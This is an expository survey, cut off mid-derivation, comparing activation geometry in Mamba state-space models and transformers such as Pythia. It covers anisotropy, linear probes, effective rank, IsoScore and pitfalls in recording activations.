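# Representation geometry in state-space models and transformers: how activations spread, and what low-rank probes find in them

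## The question and the two architectures

Representation geometry is the study of which directions a neural network's internal activations spread along, how many of the available dimensions they fill, and which of those dimensions hold a given piece of information. Most of what researchers know about it in language models comes from the transformer, the architecture that most large language models use. State-space models (SSMs) are a more recent alternative. An SSM carries past text in a fixed-size memory, which it updates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The best-known family of SSMs is Mamba.

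The two kinds of model predict text about equally well. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, compared their models with Pythia, a family of openly released transformers, using the same tokeniser, training text and training length of 300 billion tokens. At 1.4 billion parameters, Mamba reached a perplexity of 6.80 on held-out text, against 7.51 for Pythia (perplexity measures next-token prediction, and lower is better). It averaged 59.7% over six standard tasks, against 55.2% for Pythia. Pythia was not the strongest transformer available, though, and Mamba only matched a more modern transformer recipe. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, also cite earlier findings that SSMs are worse than transformers at recalling exact items from earlier in a text. Still, the two architectures are useful to compare because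 they reach similar overall scores through very different computations.

### Activations and the residual stream

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, called the token's activation or representation at that layer. The length $d$ is fixed for each model, and is 2,560 in both Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Each list is a point in $d$-dimensional space, so a passage of 500 tokens gives a cloud of 500 points at each layer. Representation geometry is the shape of these clouds.

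Layers add to the activation and never overwrite it. If $x_l$ is a token's activation on entering layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l),$$

where $f_l$ stands for whatever the layer computes, including anything it takes from other tokens. The running vector $x_l$ is the residual stream. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, write the transformer and Mamba updates side by side in this form, and the shared form is what makes a comparison possible: both architectures have a residual stream, and only $f_l$ differs.

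In a transformer, $f_l$ consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A Mamba block does both. It projects the activation up to a larger size, applies a short convolution and then a recurrence, multiplies the result by a gate, and projects it back down. Mamba blocks are smaller than transformer layers, so Gu and Dao use two blocks for each layer to match the parameter count. Mamba-2.8B therefore has 64 blocks and Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, so block 20 of Mamba does not correspond to layer 20 of Pythia.

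### Attention and recurrence

For each new token $t$, an attention layer scores $t$ against itself and each earlier token $s$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s} v_s$, where $v_s$ is a vector the layer computes from token $s$. Real models run several such sums in parallel. Attention doesn't compress the context, so the model has to store vectors for every earlier token, and the work for each new token grows with the length of the text.

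Mamba replaces that sum with a recurrence. In the notation of Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, it is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the recurrent state, and $y_t$ is the output, which passes through the gate and the final projection into the residual stream. The state has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand. In Mamba-130M it holds 16 numbers for each internal channel. Substituting the first equation into itself shows what becomes of an old token:

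$$h_t = B_t u_t + A_t B_{t-1} u_{t-1} + A_t A_{t-1} B_{t-2} u_{t-2} + \dots$$

Every token still contributes a term, but each later step multiplies that term again, and all the terms add up in the same few numbers. At token $t$, the matrix $C_t$ can change how the block reads the total, but the block can't retrieve one term separately, as attention can. Gu and Dao argue that attention is effective but computationally demanding because it compresses nothing, while a recurrent model needs less computation but its effectiveness depends on how well it compresses.

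The word "selective" in Mamba's full name, selective state space model, refers to the subscripts on $A$, $B$ and $C$. Earlier SSMs used the same matrices at every step, so a filler word and a crucial name received identical treatment. Mamba computes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current token. The underlying matrix $A$ stays constant, but it enters the recurrence as $\exp(\Delta A)$ and so varies with the token too. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, the recurrence reduces to

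$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t u_t,$$

where the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current input. With $g_t$ near 0 the token leaves no trace; with $g_t$ near 1 it wipes the state and takes its place. The effect is large on tasks that need it. In one of their tests a model had to copy certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. The Mamba block scored 56.4% with a non-selective recurrence inside it and 99.8% with the selective one.

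A hybrid model combines both kinds of layer. Jamba2, the hybrid in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's study, interleaves Mamba blocks with transformer blocks. Hybrids are useful here because two separate models always differ in more than their architecture. In a hybrid, the residual stream passes through attention and recurrence in turn, so a researcher can see what each does to the same activations.

In Mamba, a probe can read either the residual stream, which belongs to one token at one layer, or the recurrent state, which summarises everything up to that token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built comparable readouts for both and tested them on questions with a known intermediate step, such as a city the model must identify to reach the answer. In Mamba-2, the state readout recovered these intermediate concepts better than the residual-stream readout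 on all six task families. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measure only the residual stream, so their results do not establish the geometry of the state.

### Clouds, directions and probes

A cloud of points can be isotropic, with the same variance in every direction, like a ball, or anisotropic, with more variance in some directions than others, like a long, thin cigar. The covariance matrix records the spread of a cloud in $d$ dimensions as a $d \times d$ table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together around the cloud's mean. From this matrix one can compute the principal components (PCs). PC1 is the direction along which the points vary most, PC2 is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to PC1, and so on up to PC$d$. For a three-dimensional cigar whose standard deviation is 10 along its length and 1 along each of the other two axes, PC1 carries $100/102$ of the variance,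 about 98%. For a ball in 2,560 dimensions, every direction carries about 0.04%. The cigar's long axis can point in any direction, so a strongly anisotropic cloud need not have any single coordinate that stands out.

Anisotropy also has a second meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. Many papers measure it by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations as seen from the origin. If random pairs score close to 1, the activations lie in a narrow cone. But a round ball far from the origin also fits in a narrow cone, so a cloud can be anisotropic by angle and isotropic by variance. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training the model Qwen3-8B on African languages with a penalty on cosine similarity. The average similarity in the final layer fell by 0.691, but their variance-based score did not change.

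Researchers use linear probes to find out what information activations hold, which is a separate question from how the activations spread. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. A probe is a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b)$, that takes an activation $x$ and predicts some property, such as the occupation of the person a sentence mentions. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the model. In the image model ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of 94% after the first residual layer and 31% after the last. No layer can contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract. A low error also doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the information the probe found.

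A probe can find a concept along a direction other than the one with the most variance. Suppose a cigar-shaped cloud of activations contains two classes, one on the left side and one on the right, both stretching the full length. PC1 runs along the length and carries nearly all the variance but doesn't distinguish the classes, while a probe that reads the thin axis separates them perfectly. In other cases, the concept lies along the length. Knowing that one direction dominates the variance is therefore not enough to determine what that direction encodes.

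### How researchers came to worry about anisotropy

The first worry concerned word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each word in the vocabulary. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) examined a transformer for English-to-German translation and found that its embeddings lay in a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarity between almost all pairs. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, gave similar results. They attributed this to the training objective, which at each step pulls the embedding of the correct next word towards the model's current output vector and pushes every other word's embedding away from it. Most words are rare, so a typical embedding is almost always pushed, and rare words drift together because they are all pushed in nearly the same way. Gao and colleagues argued that crowded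 embeddings cannot express varied meanings or clearly separate candidate words. They added a penalty on cosine similarity, which improved perplexity by 2.0 points on the WikiText-2 benchmark and translation scores by about one point.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, extended the question from embeddings to activations in BERT and GPT-2, both transformers, and in ELMo, which uses LSTM layers. He ran sentences through each model and averaged the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. Every layer that takes context into account was anisotropic in all three models, which suggested to him that anisotropy comes with contextualising words. The ELMo result means that recurrence alone does not guarantee a wide cone of directions. It does not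 settle how variance is spread, because Ethayarajh measured angles from the origin.

He had reason to find this surprising. A more even spread had theoretical advantages in training older word vectors, which ignore context, and subtracting their mean vector had improved results on several tasks. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributed the degenerate text that language models sometimes produce to anisotropic activations, and proposed a training method that spreads them out.

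Later evidence is mixed. Meyer and Buys list studies in which reducing this kind of degeneration improved performance and others in which it had no effect or did harm. In their own experiments on nine models and ten African languages, penalizing cosine similarity brought marginal gains for the larger models, and a penalty that evened out the variance did less well. Anisotropy is easy to find, but how much it hurts performance is much less clear. The transformer results don't establish either point for SSMs, which mix tokens differently.

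### The question and a first answer

State-space models and transformers handle context through different mechanisms. The question is whether this gives their activations different geometries and, if so, whether the geometry changes how the models store concepts.

There are reasons to guess yes to both. A state-space model has to compress a long text into a fixed-size state, which might affect what it represents. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026) argue for this in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They applied sparse autoencoders, which re-describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, to Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. They found separate features in Pythia for distinct formatting quirks, while Mamba lumped unrelated syntactic oddities into what they call "junk drawer" neurons. But two small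 models of unequal size are weak evidence for a claim about architectures. An equally simple argument for the opposite guess is that both kinds of model learn to predict the same text, which may determine most of what they need to represent.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz claim that the residual streams of SSMs spread their variance far more evenly across dimensions than those of transformers, where a single direction dominates. They also claim that this difference barely affects concepts, because probes need about the same number of directions to read a fact from either architecture, and the transformer's dominant direction holds no extra share of that fact.

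Both halves need testing. The second rests on what probes can decode, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz themselves caution that decoding does not establish a causal link to the text a model generates. The first may depend on which layer one examines. Hoang and colleagues tested a related question on 21 models and found that SSM activations use slightly more directions than transformer activations on average at the richest layer, but far fewer at the output.

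## Choosing the models, the activations and the text

To compare the geometry of two models, a researcher must first choose the models, which of their internal vectors to record, and the tokens to record them for. Published measurements of the Mamba family range from activations that spread almost evenly to sentence vectors that all point the same way, and much of that disagreement comes from these choices.

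### Matched pairs of models

To attribute a difference in geometry to architecture, a researcher needs two models that differ in little else. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz work mainly with Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. Both have about 1.4 billion parameters and activations of 2,048 numbers, and both were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They also share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so each activation in Pythia can be matched with Mamba's activation for the same token in the same context. This matching would fail if the models cut a sentence differently, because their activations would represent different pieces of text and could differ in number.

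Mamba-1.4B has 48 blocks and Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 24 of Mamba with layer 12 of Pythia. Mamba still takes twice as many steps from input to output, which affects some measurements. For each model, Hoang and colleagues took the average distance of a layer's activations from the midpoint of the layers on either side and divided it by the total variation across all layers, so a lower score means a steadier path through the network. Mamba-1.4B scored 0.162 and Pythia-1.4B scored 0.289. The gap between architectures was much smaller among models with 24 layers, where five recurrent models scored between 0.244 and 0.263 and two transformers scored 0.289 and 0.324. None of the five is the original Mamba, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that Mamba-1.4B scores so low partly because it takes more,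 smaller steps.

Matching models by depth instead can leave them far apart in size. The only transformer in the study with the same 64 layers as Mamba-2.8B is Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. A researcher can usually match size or depth but not both.

The second pair in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz is Falcon-7B, a transformer, and FalconMamba-7B, a Mamba-type model without attention. They share a tokeniser and a nominal size, but the study doesn't report their depth, width or training data, any of which could matter. Width limits how many dimensions a model can use. If two models each use 1,500 dimensions, one with 2,000 available fills 75% of its space, while one with 4,000 fills 38%. Differences in training data would be harder to correct for. The Falcon pair is therefore useful evidence that a contrast recurs at a larger size, but weaker evidence than the Pythia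 pair about what causes it.

Two well-matched pairs of models can give opposite answers about whether an SSM or a transformer uses more of its activation space. Hoang and colleagues measured this by dividing the effective rank of the activations, a count of the dimensions in use, by its largest possible value. At the layer where this fraction peaks, the transformer Pythia-2.8B reached 0.525 and the SSM Mamba-2.8B reached 0.606. Mamba2-2.7B, from the next generation of the Mamba family, reached only 0.488, less than the transformer. All three models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokeniser.

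Transformers also differ a good deal from one another. GPT-Neo-2.7B, another transformer trained on the Pile but with a different tokeniser, peaked at 0.383, which is further from Pythia-2.8B's peak than Mamba-2.8B's is. A gap between one transformer and one SSM could therefore easily come from something other than the difference between attention and recurrence, so a researcher needs several models of each kind to see how much they vary.

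The label "SSM" also covers different models in different papers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use it only for the Mamba architecture, while Hoang and colleagues apply it to nine models, including relatives such as RWKV-7 and DeltaNet that have other recurrences. At the network's output, the four Mamba and Mamba-2 models among these nine used between 0.175 and 0.201 of the available rank, while DeltaNet-1.3B used 0.455, above the transformer average of 0.416. An average over all nine therefore describes neither the Mamba models nor their relatives well.

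### Which vector to record

A Mamba model's representation of a token could be any of four vectors: the residual stream $x_l$, the output $f_l(x_l)$ that a block adds to it, the recurrent state $h_t$ inside the block, or the stream after the last block, which the model normalises once more before predicting the next token. Researchers have measured all four, sometimes unintentionally.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how easy it is to save the wrong activations from Mamba. The paper mainly studies what happens after deleting the direction a probe has found, so the probe and the deletion must act on the same vector. In the Mamba code, a block returns its own output and a "residual". This residual is the stream before the block adds its output, $x_l$, although the name suggests the stream afterwards, $x_{l+1}$. A researcher who saves only the residual therefore gets every layer one block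 too early. Jiang found that the error, as a fraction of the correct vector's length, was 0.31 in the middle of the stack and over 0.90 at either end.

Since the missing part is exactly $f_l(x_l)$, these figures also mean that the first and last blocks add vectors almost as long as the stream itself. An error of one block may barely change a plot of spread against depth in the middle of a 48-block model, but at the ends it replaces one cloud of activations with a very different one. This matters here because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz find that SSMs have a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size at all but the final layers, so the exception to their main result is in the layers where the error is largest.

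Transformers have a similar problem. In Pythia, the standard option for returning every layer's activations gives the stream before each layer, then a last entry taken after the final normalisation. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, a probe on the last entry therefore reads a normalised vector, while an intervention on the last layer changes the vector before normalisation. Jiang dropped one comparison at that layer because its two halves concerned different quantities. The code gave no error in either case. The remedy was to use the same code in both architectures to capture the stream after each block and to intervene on it.

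Normalisation can change the apparent spread considerably. If 999 tokens have activations of length 1 pointing in random directions, and one token has an activation of length 100, the direction of that one activation accounts for about 91% of the variance. Rescaling every activation to length 1 removes this dominance and leaves the other 999 unchanged. Final normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can stretch or shrink the spread further.

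A figure for the last layer needs a note on whether it includes any final normalisation. Hoang and colleagues say theirs does when the model has one. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe their vectors as the residual stream and don't mention final normalisation, so the two studies may have measured different vectors at the last layer even when they used the same model.

### The case of Mamba-130M

The choice of vector matters most in interpreting Wagh and Singh, whose results seem to contradict the claim that SSMs spread their activations evenly. They tested whether vectors read from Mamba's recurrence, either at the end of a sentence or at regular points along the way, could summarize the preceding text without training Mamba further. They froze Mamba-130M, extracted one vector per sentence in several ways, and trained a small classifier on each kind of vector. The classifier had a hidden layer,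 so it was slightly more powerful than a linear probe.

One method took the raw recurrent state after the last token and averaged the 16 numbers in each channel. A second cut the text into patches of 32 tokens, carried the state across the boundaries, and took the block's token output at the last token of each patch, after the gate and the output projection. A third averaged the token outputs over the whole sentence. For calibration, the same was done with RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size whose training lets it use the words on both sides of a token.

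The raw state did worst on CoLA, a benchmark for judging whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. Wagh and Singh score it by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a classifier that ignores its input. The raw state scored 0.000 in all three training runs. The classifier labelled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not.

They attribute this to anisotropy. The mean cosine similarity between the raw states of unrelated sentences was 0.9999, an angle of about 0.8 degrees. In the vectors for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement, the first eight numbers differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. They argue that a classifier given nearly the same input every time can do no better than guess the more common answer.

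This doesn't contradict Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, because the two studies measured different things. One measured how variance is shared among directions in the residual stream, using every token, in models of 1.4 billion parameters and more. The other measured angles from the origin, using one vector per sentence from a model a tenth of that size or less. Both results could hold for the same set of vectors, since vectors can point in similar directions from the origin and still have their variance spread evenly.

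It is harder to tell whether the anisotropy is confined to the raw state. The caption to Wagh and Singh's heatmap of cosine similarities suggests that it is, but their introduction attributes the anisotropy to Mamba's token outputs. On the ten unrelated sentences in the heatmap, the raw states had a mean cosine of 0.9999 and the averaged token outputs only 0.453, which supports the caption. But they also measured cosines on STS-B, a benchmark of 1,500 sentence pairs with human ratings of similarity, and found a different pattern.

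| Vector for each sentence | CoLA, Matthews correlation | SST-2, accuracy | STS-B, mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M, raw final state | 0.000 | 79.0% | 0.9992 |
| Mamba-130M, output at patch boundaries | 0.246 | 80.5% | 0.9999 |
| Mamba-130M, mean of token outputs | 0.253 | 84.4% | 0.9966 |
| RoBERTa, first token | 0.265 | 82.8% | 0.9985 |
| RoBERTa, mean of tokens | 0.475 | 87.7% | 0.9839 |

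The most anisotropic vectors in the last column are the patch-boundary outputs, which come after the projection. The raw state is slightly less anisotropic. Averaged token outputs rise from 0.453 on the ten sentences to 0.9966 here. Some rise is expected, since the average runs over STS-B pairs and many of those are close in meaning, but the paper doesn't establish whether that explains so large an increase. RoBERTa's cosines are also above 0.98. By this measure, Mamba-130M is somewhat more anisotropic than a transformer of its size, and its raw state is not unusual.

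A high cosine doesn't explain the raw state's zero on CoLA either. The patch-boundary outputs had the highest cosine in the table, yet a classifier scored 0.246 with them, almost the best Mamba result. A classifier can use small differences between vectors that point in roughly the same direction. The raw state also reached 79.0% on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and no classifier could do that if its input were constant. Neither comparison is exact, because the SST-2 result comes from a single training run and the cosines were measured on different sentences from the accuracies. The raw state may hold little information about grammatical acceptability in particular, or training may have got stuck on the majority answer, which is right for 69% of CoLA's validation sentences. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

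Plain averaging did better overall than patch summaries in the remaining results, which also come from single runs. Patch boundaries were slightly better on a paraphrase benchmark, but on long film reviews, averaging all 512 tokens gave 87.2% accuracy. A classifier on patch summaries reached 73.7%, and a small transformer that combined the summaries reached 51.2%, which is near chance.

Wagh and Singh also offer a mechanism. The state decays slowly, so contributions pile up, and the matrix $B$ that writes to it is built from the same learned projection whatever the text. If most writes share a direction, that direction comes to dominate. To test whether they could undo this, they changed the recurrence so that part of each write along the existing state is removed. With $w_t = B_t u_t$ as the write,

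$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + w_t - \eta\,\frac{h_{t-1}^{\top} w_t}{\lVert h_{t-1} \rVert^2}\, h_{t-1}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ every write is perpendicular to the state, and at $\eta = 0$ the model is unchanged. They tried only $\eta = 0.5$ and did not retrain the model. The mean cosine stayed at 0.9999, and the agreement between cosine similarity and human ratings on STS-B fell from 0.316 to 0.259. They conclude that the bias is in the trained weights and that correcting it would need training. They did not examine $B$ directly.

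Later work on Mamba-2 supports the mechanism but not the extreme number. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, recorded the raw states of five Mamba-2 models, from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. The leading direction of the state lines up closely with the average write (a median cosine of 0.88 to 0.95), while successive individual writes agree much less (0.51 to 0.54). This means a constant component accumulates and the content varies around it. But the mean cosine between states from different texts was only 0.31 to 0.43 in the typical layer, though it reached 0.99 in some early layers. Wagh and Singh don't state which layer their states came from, and that alone might change the figure a lot. The two studies also used different generations of Mamba and prepared the state differently,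 so the comparison can't show which of these factors matters most.

Shang and colleagues show that a Mamba-type model can have a lopsided state. In the median attention-like head, the leading direction held 87% to 93% of the state's energy, meaning its mean squared size with no mean subtracted. About nine heads in ten had an effective rank of two or less, although heads in a few early-to-middle layers reached 12.8. The part of the state that reaches the block's output was spread over roughly ten times as many directions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, by contrast, report that Mamba's residual stream is spread nearly evenly across directions, so the geometry of "Mamba's representations" depends on which vector is measured.

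### Tokens from one text or from many

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran their models on 1,500 samples of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. They kept up to 512 tokens of each, about 500,000 in all. For each layer, they pooled all the activations into one cloud and computed the three measures on it. To check that the sample was large enough, they repeated this on five random subsets of the corpus, each of about 500,000 tokens. The standard deviation across subsets, averaged over layers, was at most about 0.5% of the mean for all three measures, and about 1% in the worst layer, so sampling noise is negligible. All five subsets came from the same corpus, so the check doesn't show whether the results hold for other kinds of text.

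Hoang and colleagues instead computed effective rank within a single input of 2,000 tokens and averaged the results over inputs. They repeated this on seven datasets, including news, dialogue, scientific papers and government reports. This measures something different. When one pools $K$ texts of equal length, the covariance of the whole cloud is

$$\Sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Sigma_k + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^{\top},$$

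where $\Sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ are the covariance and mean of text $k$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The first term is the spread within texts and the second is the spread between their centres. Measured around its own mean, a single text shows only its own $\Sigma_k$.

Pooling texts can give a very different result from measuring each one separately. Suppose that activations have 100 dimensions, with variance 1 along each of them within any one text. A cooking article and a legal document of the same length have means that differ along only one axis, where the article is at +10 and the document is at −10. Measured alone, each text is isotropic, with 1% of the variance in every direction. Pooled, the axis between them has a variance of 101 out of a total of 200, so PC1 holds just over 50%. From the pooled figure alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the model squeezes its tokens into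 one direction, when that direction only separates the two subjects. Pooling is right for studying how a model uses its space over language in general, but a researcher who wants to know how much the model distinguishes the tokens of one document has to measure within that document.

Using a single input also limits the effective rank. An input of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 points, which can't occupy more than 2,000 directions, so for a model with activations of 2,560 numbers the effective rank can be at most 78% of the width. Hoang and colleagues divide the effective rank by the number of tokens or the width, whichever is smaller, so that the maximum is always 1. With half a million tokens, the width is the only limit, so raw effective ranks from the two studies are not comparable.

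Hoang and colleagues found that the effective rank of Mamba-1.4B peaks at 0.558 of the possible rank, or about 1,120 directions out of 2,000, while that of Pythia-1.4B peaks at 0.470, or 940. At the final layer, Mamba falls to 0.201, about 400 directions, and Pythia stays at 0.444, nearly 890. These results broadly match the pooled finding that Mamba has the higher effective rank everywhere except near the output, so which model's activations are more spread out depends on the layer measured.

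Which family peaks higher can also depend on the text. Averaged over the models in each family, SSMs had the higher peak on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of prompts that ask a question about several documents, one of which contains the answer. The average peaks were close, at 0.493 for SSMs and 0.476 for transformers, so it makes sense that one kind of text could reverse the order. The finding that transformers keep more of their peak at the output is more robust, since it held on all seven datasets.

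A researcher can keep the activations of every token or only some. To study concepts rather than spread, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz switch to Wikipedia sentences that state a fact, and keep only the activation at the last token of each answer, where the answer might be the name of a capital city. These activations don't include the variation between tokens in a sentence, and most come from names or nouns. Their principal components may differ from those of activations from all the tokens in ordinary text, so a researcher who finds a dominant direction in ordinary text has to look for it again in the sentences on which the probe will run.

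### A checklist before measuring

1. Confirm that the two models share a tokeniser and training data, and look up their depth and width. If the widths differ, give dimension counts as a fraction of the width.
2. Compare layers at the same relative depth, and repeat the comparison with at least one other model of each kind.
3. Record the residual stream after each block and before the final normalisation. As a test, add the next block's output to the saved vector. The sum should equal the vector saved for that next block.
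4. If the recurrent state is the object of study, report its layer and how the matrix became a vector, and don't compare its spread with that of a residual stream.
5. Give the corpus, the number of texts, the tokens taken from each, and whether one point stands for a token or a whole sentence.
6. Measure spread both within single texts and across the pooled corpus, then repeat it on a different kind of text.

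## Measuring how widely activations spread

Activations saved from one layer form a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. Most measures of spread begin by subtracting the mean activation $\mu$ from every row, which moves the cloud to the origin, and then taking the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ of the result. Each singular value belongs to one principal component and is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. The variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix,

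$$\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / N.$$

This list of numbers is the spectrum of the cloud. A ball-shaped cloud has a flat spectrum, and a cigar-shaped cloud has one large value followed by small ones. Common measures reduce the spectrum to a single number in different ways, and two of them can differ by a factor of 200 on the same cloud. Mean pairwise cosine, the most popular older measure, doesn't use the spectrum.

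### Mean cosine depends on where the cloud is

To compute the mean cosine, a researcher rescales every activation to length 1, giving $\hat{x}_i = x_i / \lVert x_i \rVert$, and averages the products of all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \hat{x}_i \cdot \hat{x}_j = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{x}_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

The sum also pairs each activation with itself, but this makes little difference when $N$ is large. The right-hand side is the squared length of the average direction. It is near 1 when the activations point roughly the same way from the origin and 0 when their directions cancel out, whatever the shape of the cloud.

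Suppose an isotropic cloud of activations in 768 dimensions has variance 1 in every direction and a mean of length 100. The squared length of a typical activation is about $100^2 + 768$. Two activations have only the mean in common, so their cosine is about $10{,}000 / 10{,}768 = 0.93$. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine down to 0 without changing the shape of the cloud. The average cosine can also make an anisotropic cloud look isotropic. A long, thin cloud centred on the origin has an average cosine of 0, because for every activation at one end there is another at the opposite end.

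Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) found in *IsoScore* that the mean vector of GPT-2's activations on WikiText-2 had entries ranging from −32 to 198. To test how the mean affects cosine similarity, they drew 100,000 points from an isotropic ten-dimensional Gaussian and raised every coordinate of the mean from 0 to 20. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0 to nearly 1, although the covariance stayed the same.

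Training with a penalty on cosine similarity can lower the similarity without spreading the activations, as it did for Meyer and Buys. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT with such a penalty. It moved the mean activation towards zero, mostly along a single coordinate, but the final layers still scored only 0.004 to 0.007 on a variance-based measure of spread that runs from 0 to 1.

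The literature still mixes two ideas, that activations lie in a narrow cone and that they concentrate along a few directions. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) introduce anisotropy as a narrow cone with high pairwise cosines, then connect it with concentration along a few dominant directions. They also warn that some published conclusions rest on brittle metrics. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that transformer activations collapse into a "cone-like geometry", but none of their three measures uses angles, and a dominant principal component doesn't imply a cone.

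Cosines between particular pairs of activations remain useful for finding neighbours. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) subtracts the mean first, so that a shared offset doesn't make all tokens look similar. After this, the average cosine over all pairs is close to 0 and no longer distinguishes one set of activations from another.

### Counting dimensions from the spectrum

The PC1 share is the simplest summary of the spectrum:

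$$\text{PC1 share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The top principal component's share of the variance depends only on the largest variance and the total. If activations are isotropic in $d$ dimensions, the share is $1/d$, so the same share indicates different amounts of spread at different widths. A share of 1% means the variance is spread evenly in 100 dimensions, but it is twenty times the even share in 2,000.

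The participation ratio takes every direction into account:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $k$ when $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, so people read it as a count of dimensions in use. If those $k$ variances are unequal, the ratio falls between 1 and $k$ and depends most heavily on the largest ones, because its denominator sums the squared variances.

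The effective rank also equals $k$ in that case, but it gets there through entropy. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, turn the singular values into weights that sum to 1 and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, and taking its exponential converts it back into a number of directions. Roy and Vetterli prove that this number, the effective rank, lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and doesn't change when the matrix is rotated or rescaled. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to image models, adding a tiny constant to each weight for numerical stability. What Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call RankMe is therefore the effective rank of a matrix of activations.

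The definition of effective rank accepts any matrix, so two papers can both report an "effective rank" and mean quite different quantities. The singular values of the activation matrix are proportional to standard deviations, while those of the covariance matrix are variances. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the idea with the covariance matrix of two correlated variables. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, also uses a covariance or correlation matrix, taking the entropy of its eigenvalues.

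The choice also affects what the count means. Roy and Vetterli justify their count by showing that it gives the average number of significant coefficients needed to describe a random vector with variance $\sigma_i$ along direction $i$. Activations have variance proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, so when the input is the activation matrix, the count describes a hypothetical distribution with a much flatter spectrum than the real one.

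### IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to run from 0, for a cloud on a single line, to 1, for a perfectly isotropic one. The algorithm rotates the cloud onto its principal components, collects the variances in a vector $\lambda$, and rescales the vector to length $\sqrt{d}$:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\lambda}{\lVert\lambda\rVert}.$$

It then measures the distance from $\hat{\lambda}$ to a vector of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, which is what an isotropic cloud would give, and divides by the largest distance possible. The result is the isotropy defect:

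$$\delta = \frac{\lVert\hat{\lambda} - \mathbf{1}\rVert}{\sqrt{2(d - \sqrt{d})}}.$$

Two more steps turn the defect into a fraction of dimensions used, $\phi$, and stretch that fraction to fill the range from 0 to 1:

$$\phi = \frac{\left(d - \delta^2 (d - \sqrt{d})\right)^2}{d^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{d\,\phi - 1}{d - 1}.$$

Most of this cancels. Both $\hat{\lambda}$ and $\mathbf{1}$ have squared length $d$, so

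$$\lVert\hat{\lambda} - \mathbf{1}\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\sum_i \hat{\lambda}_i = 2d - 2\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lVert\lambda\rVert} = 2\left(d - \sqrt{d \cdot \text{PR}}\right),$$

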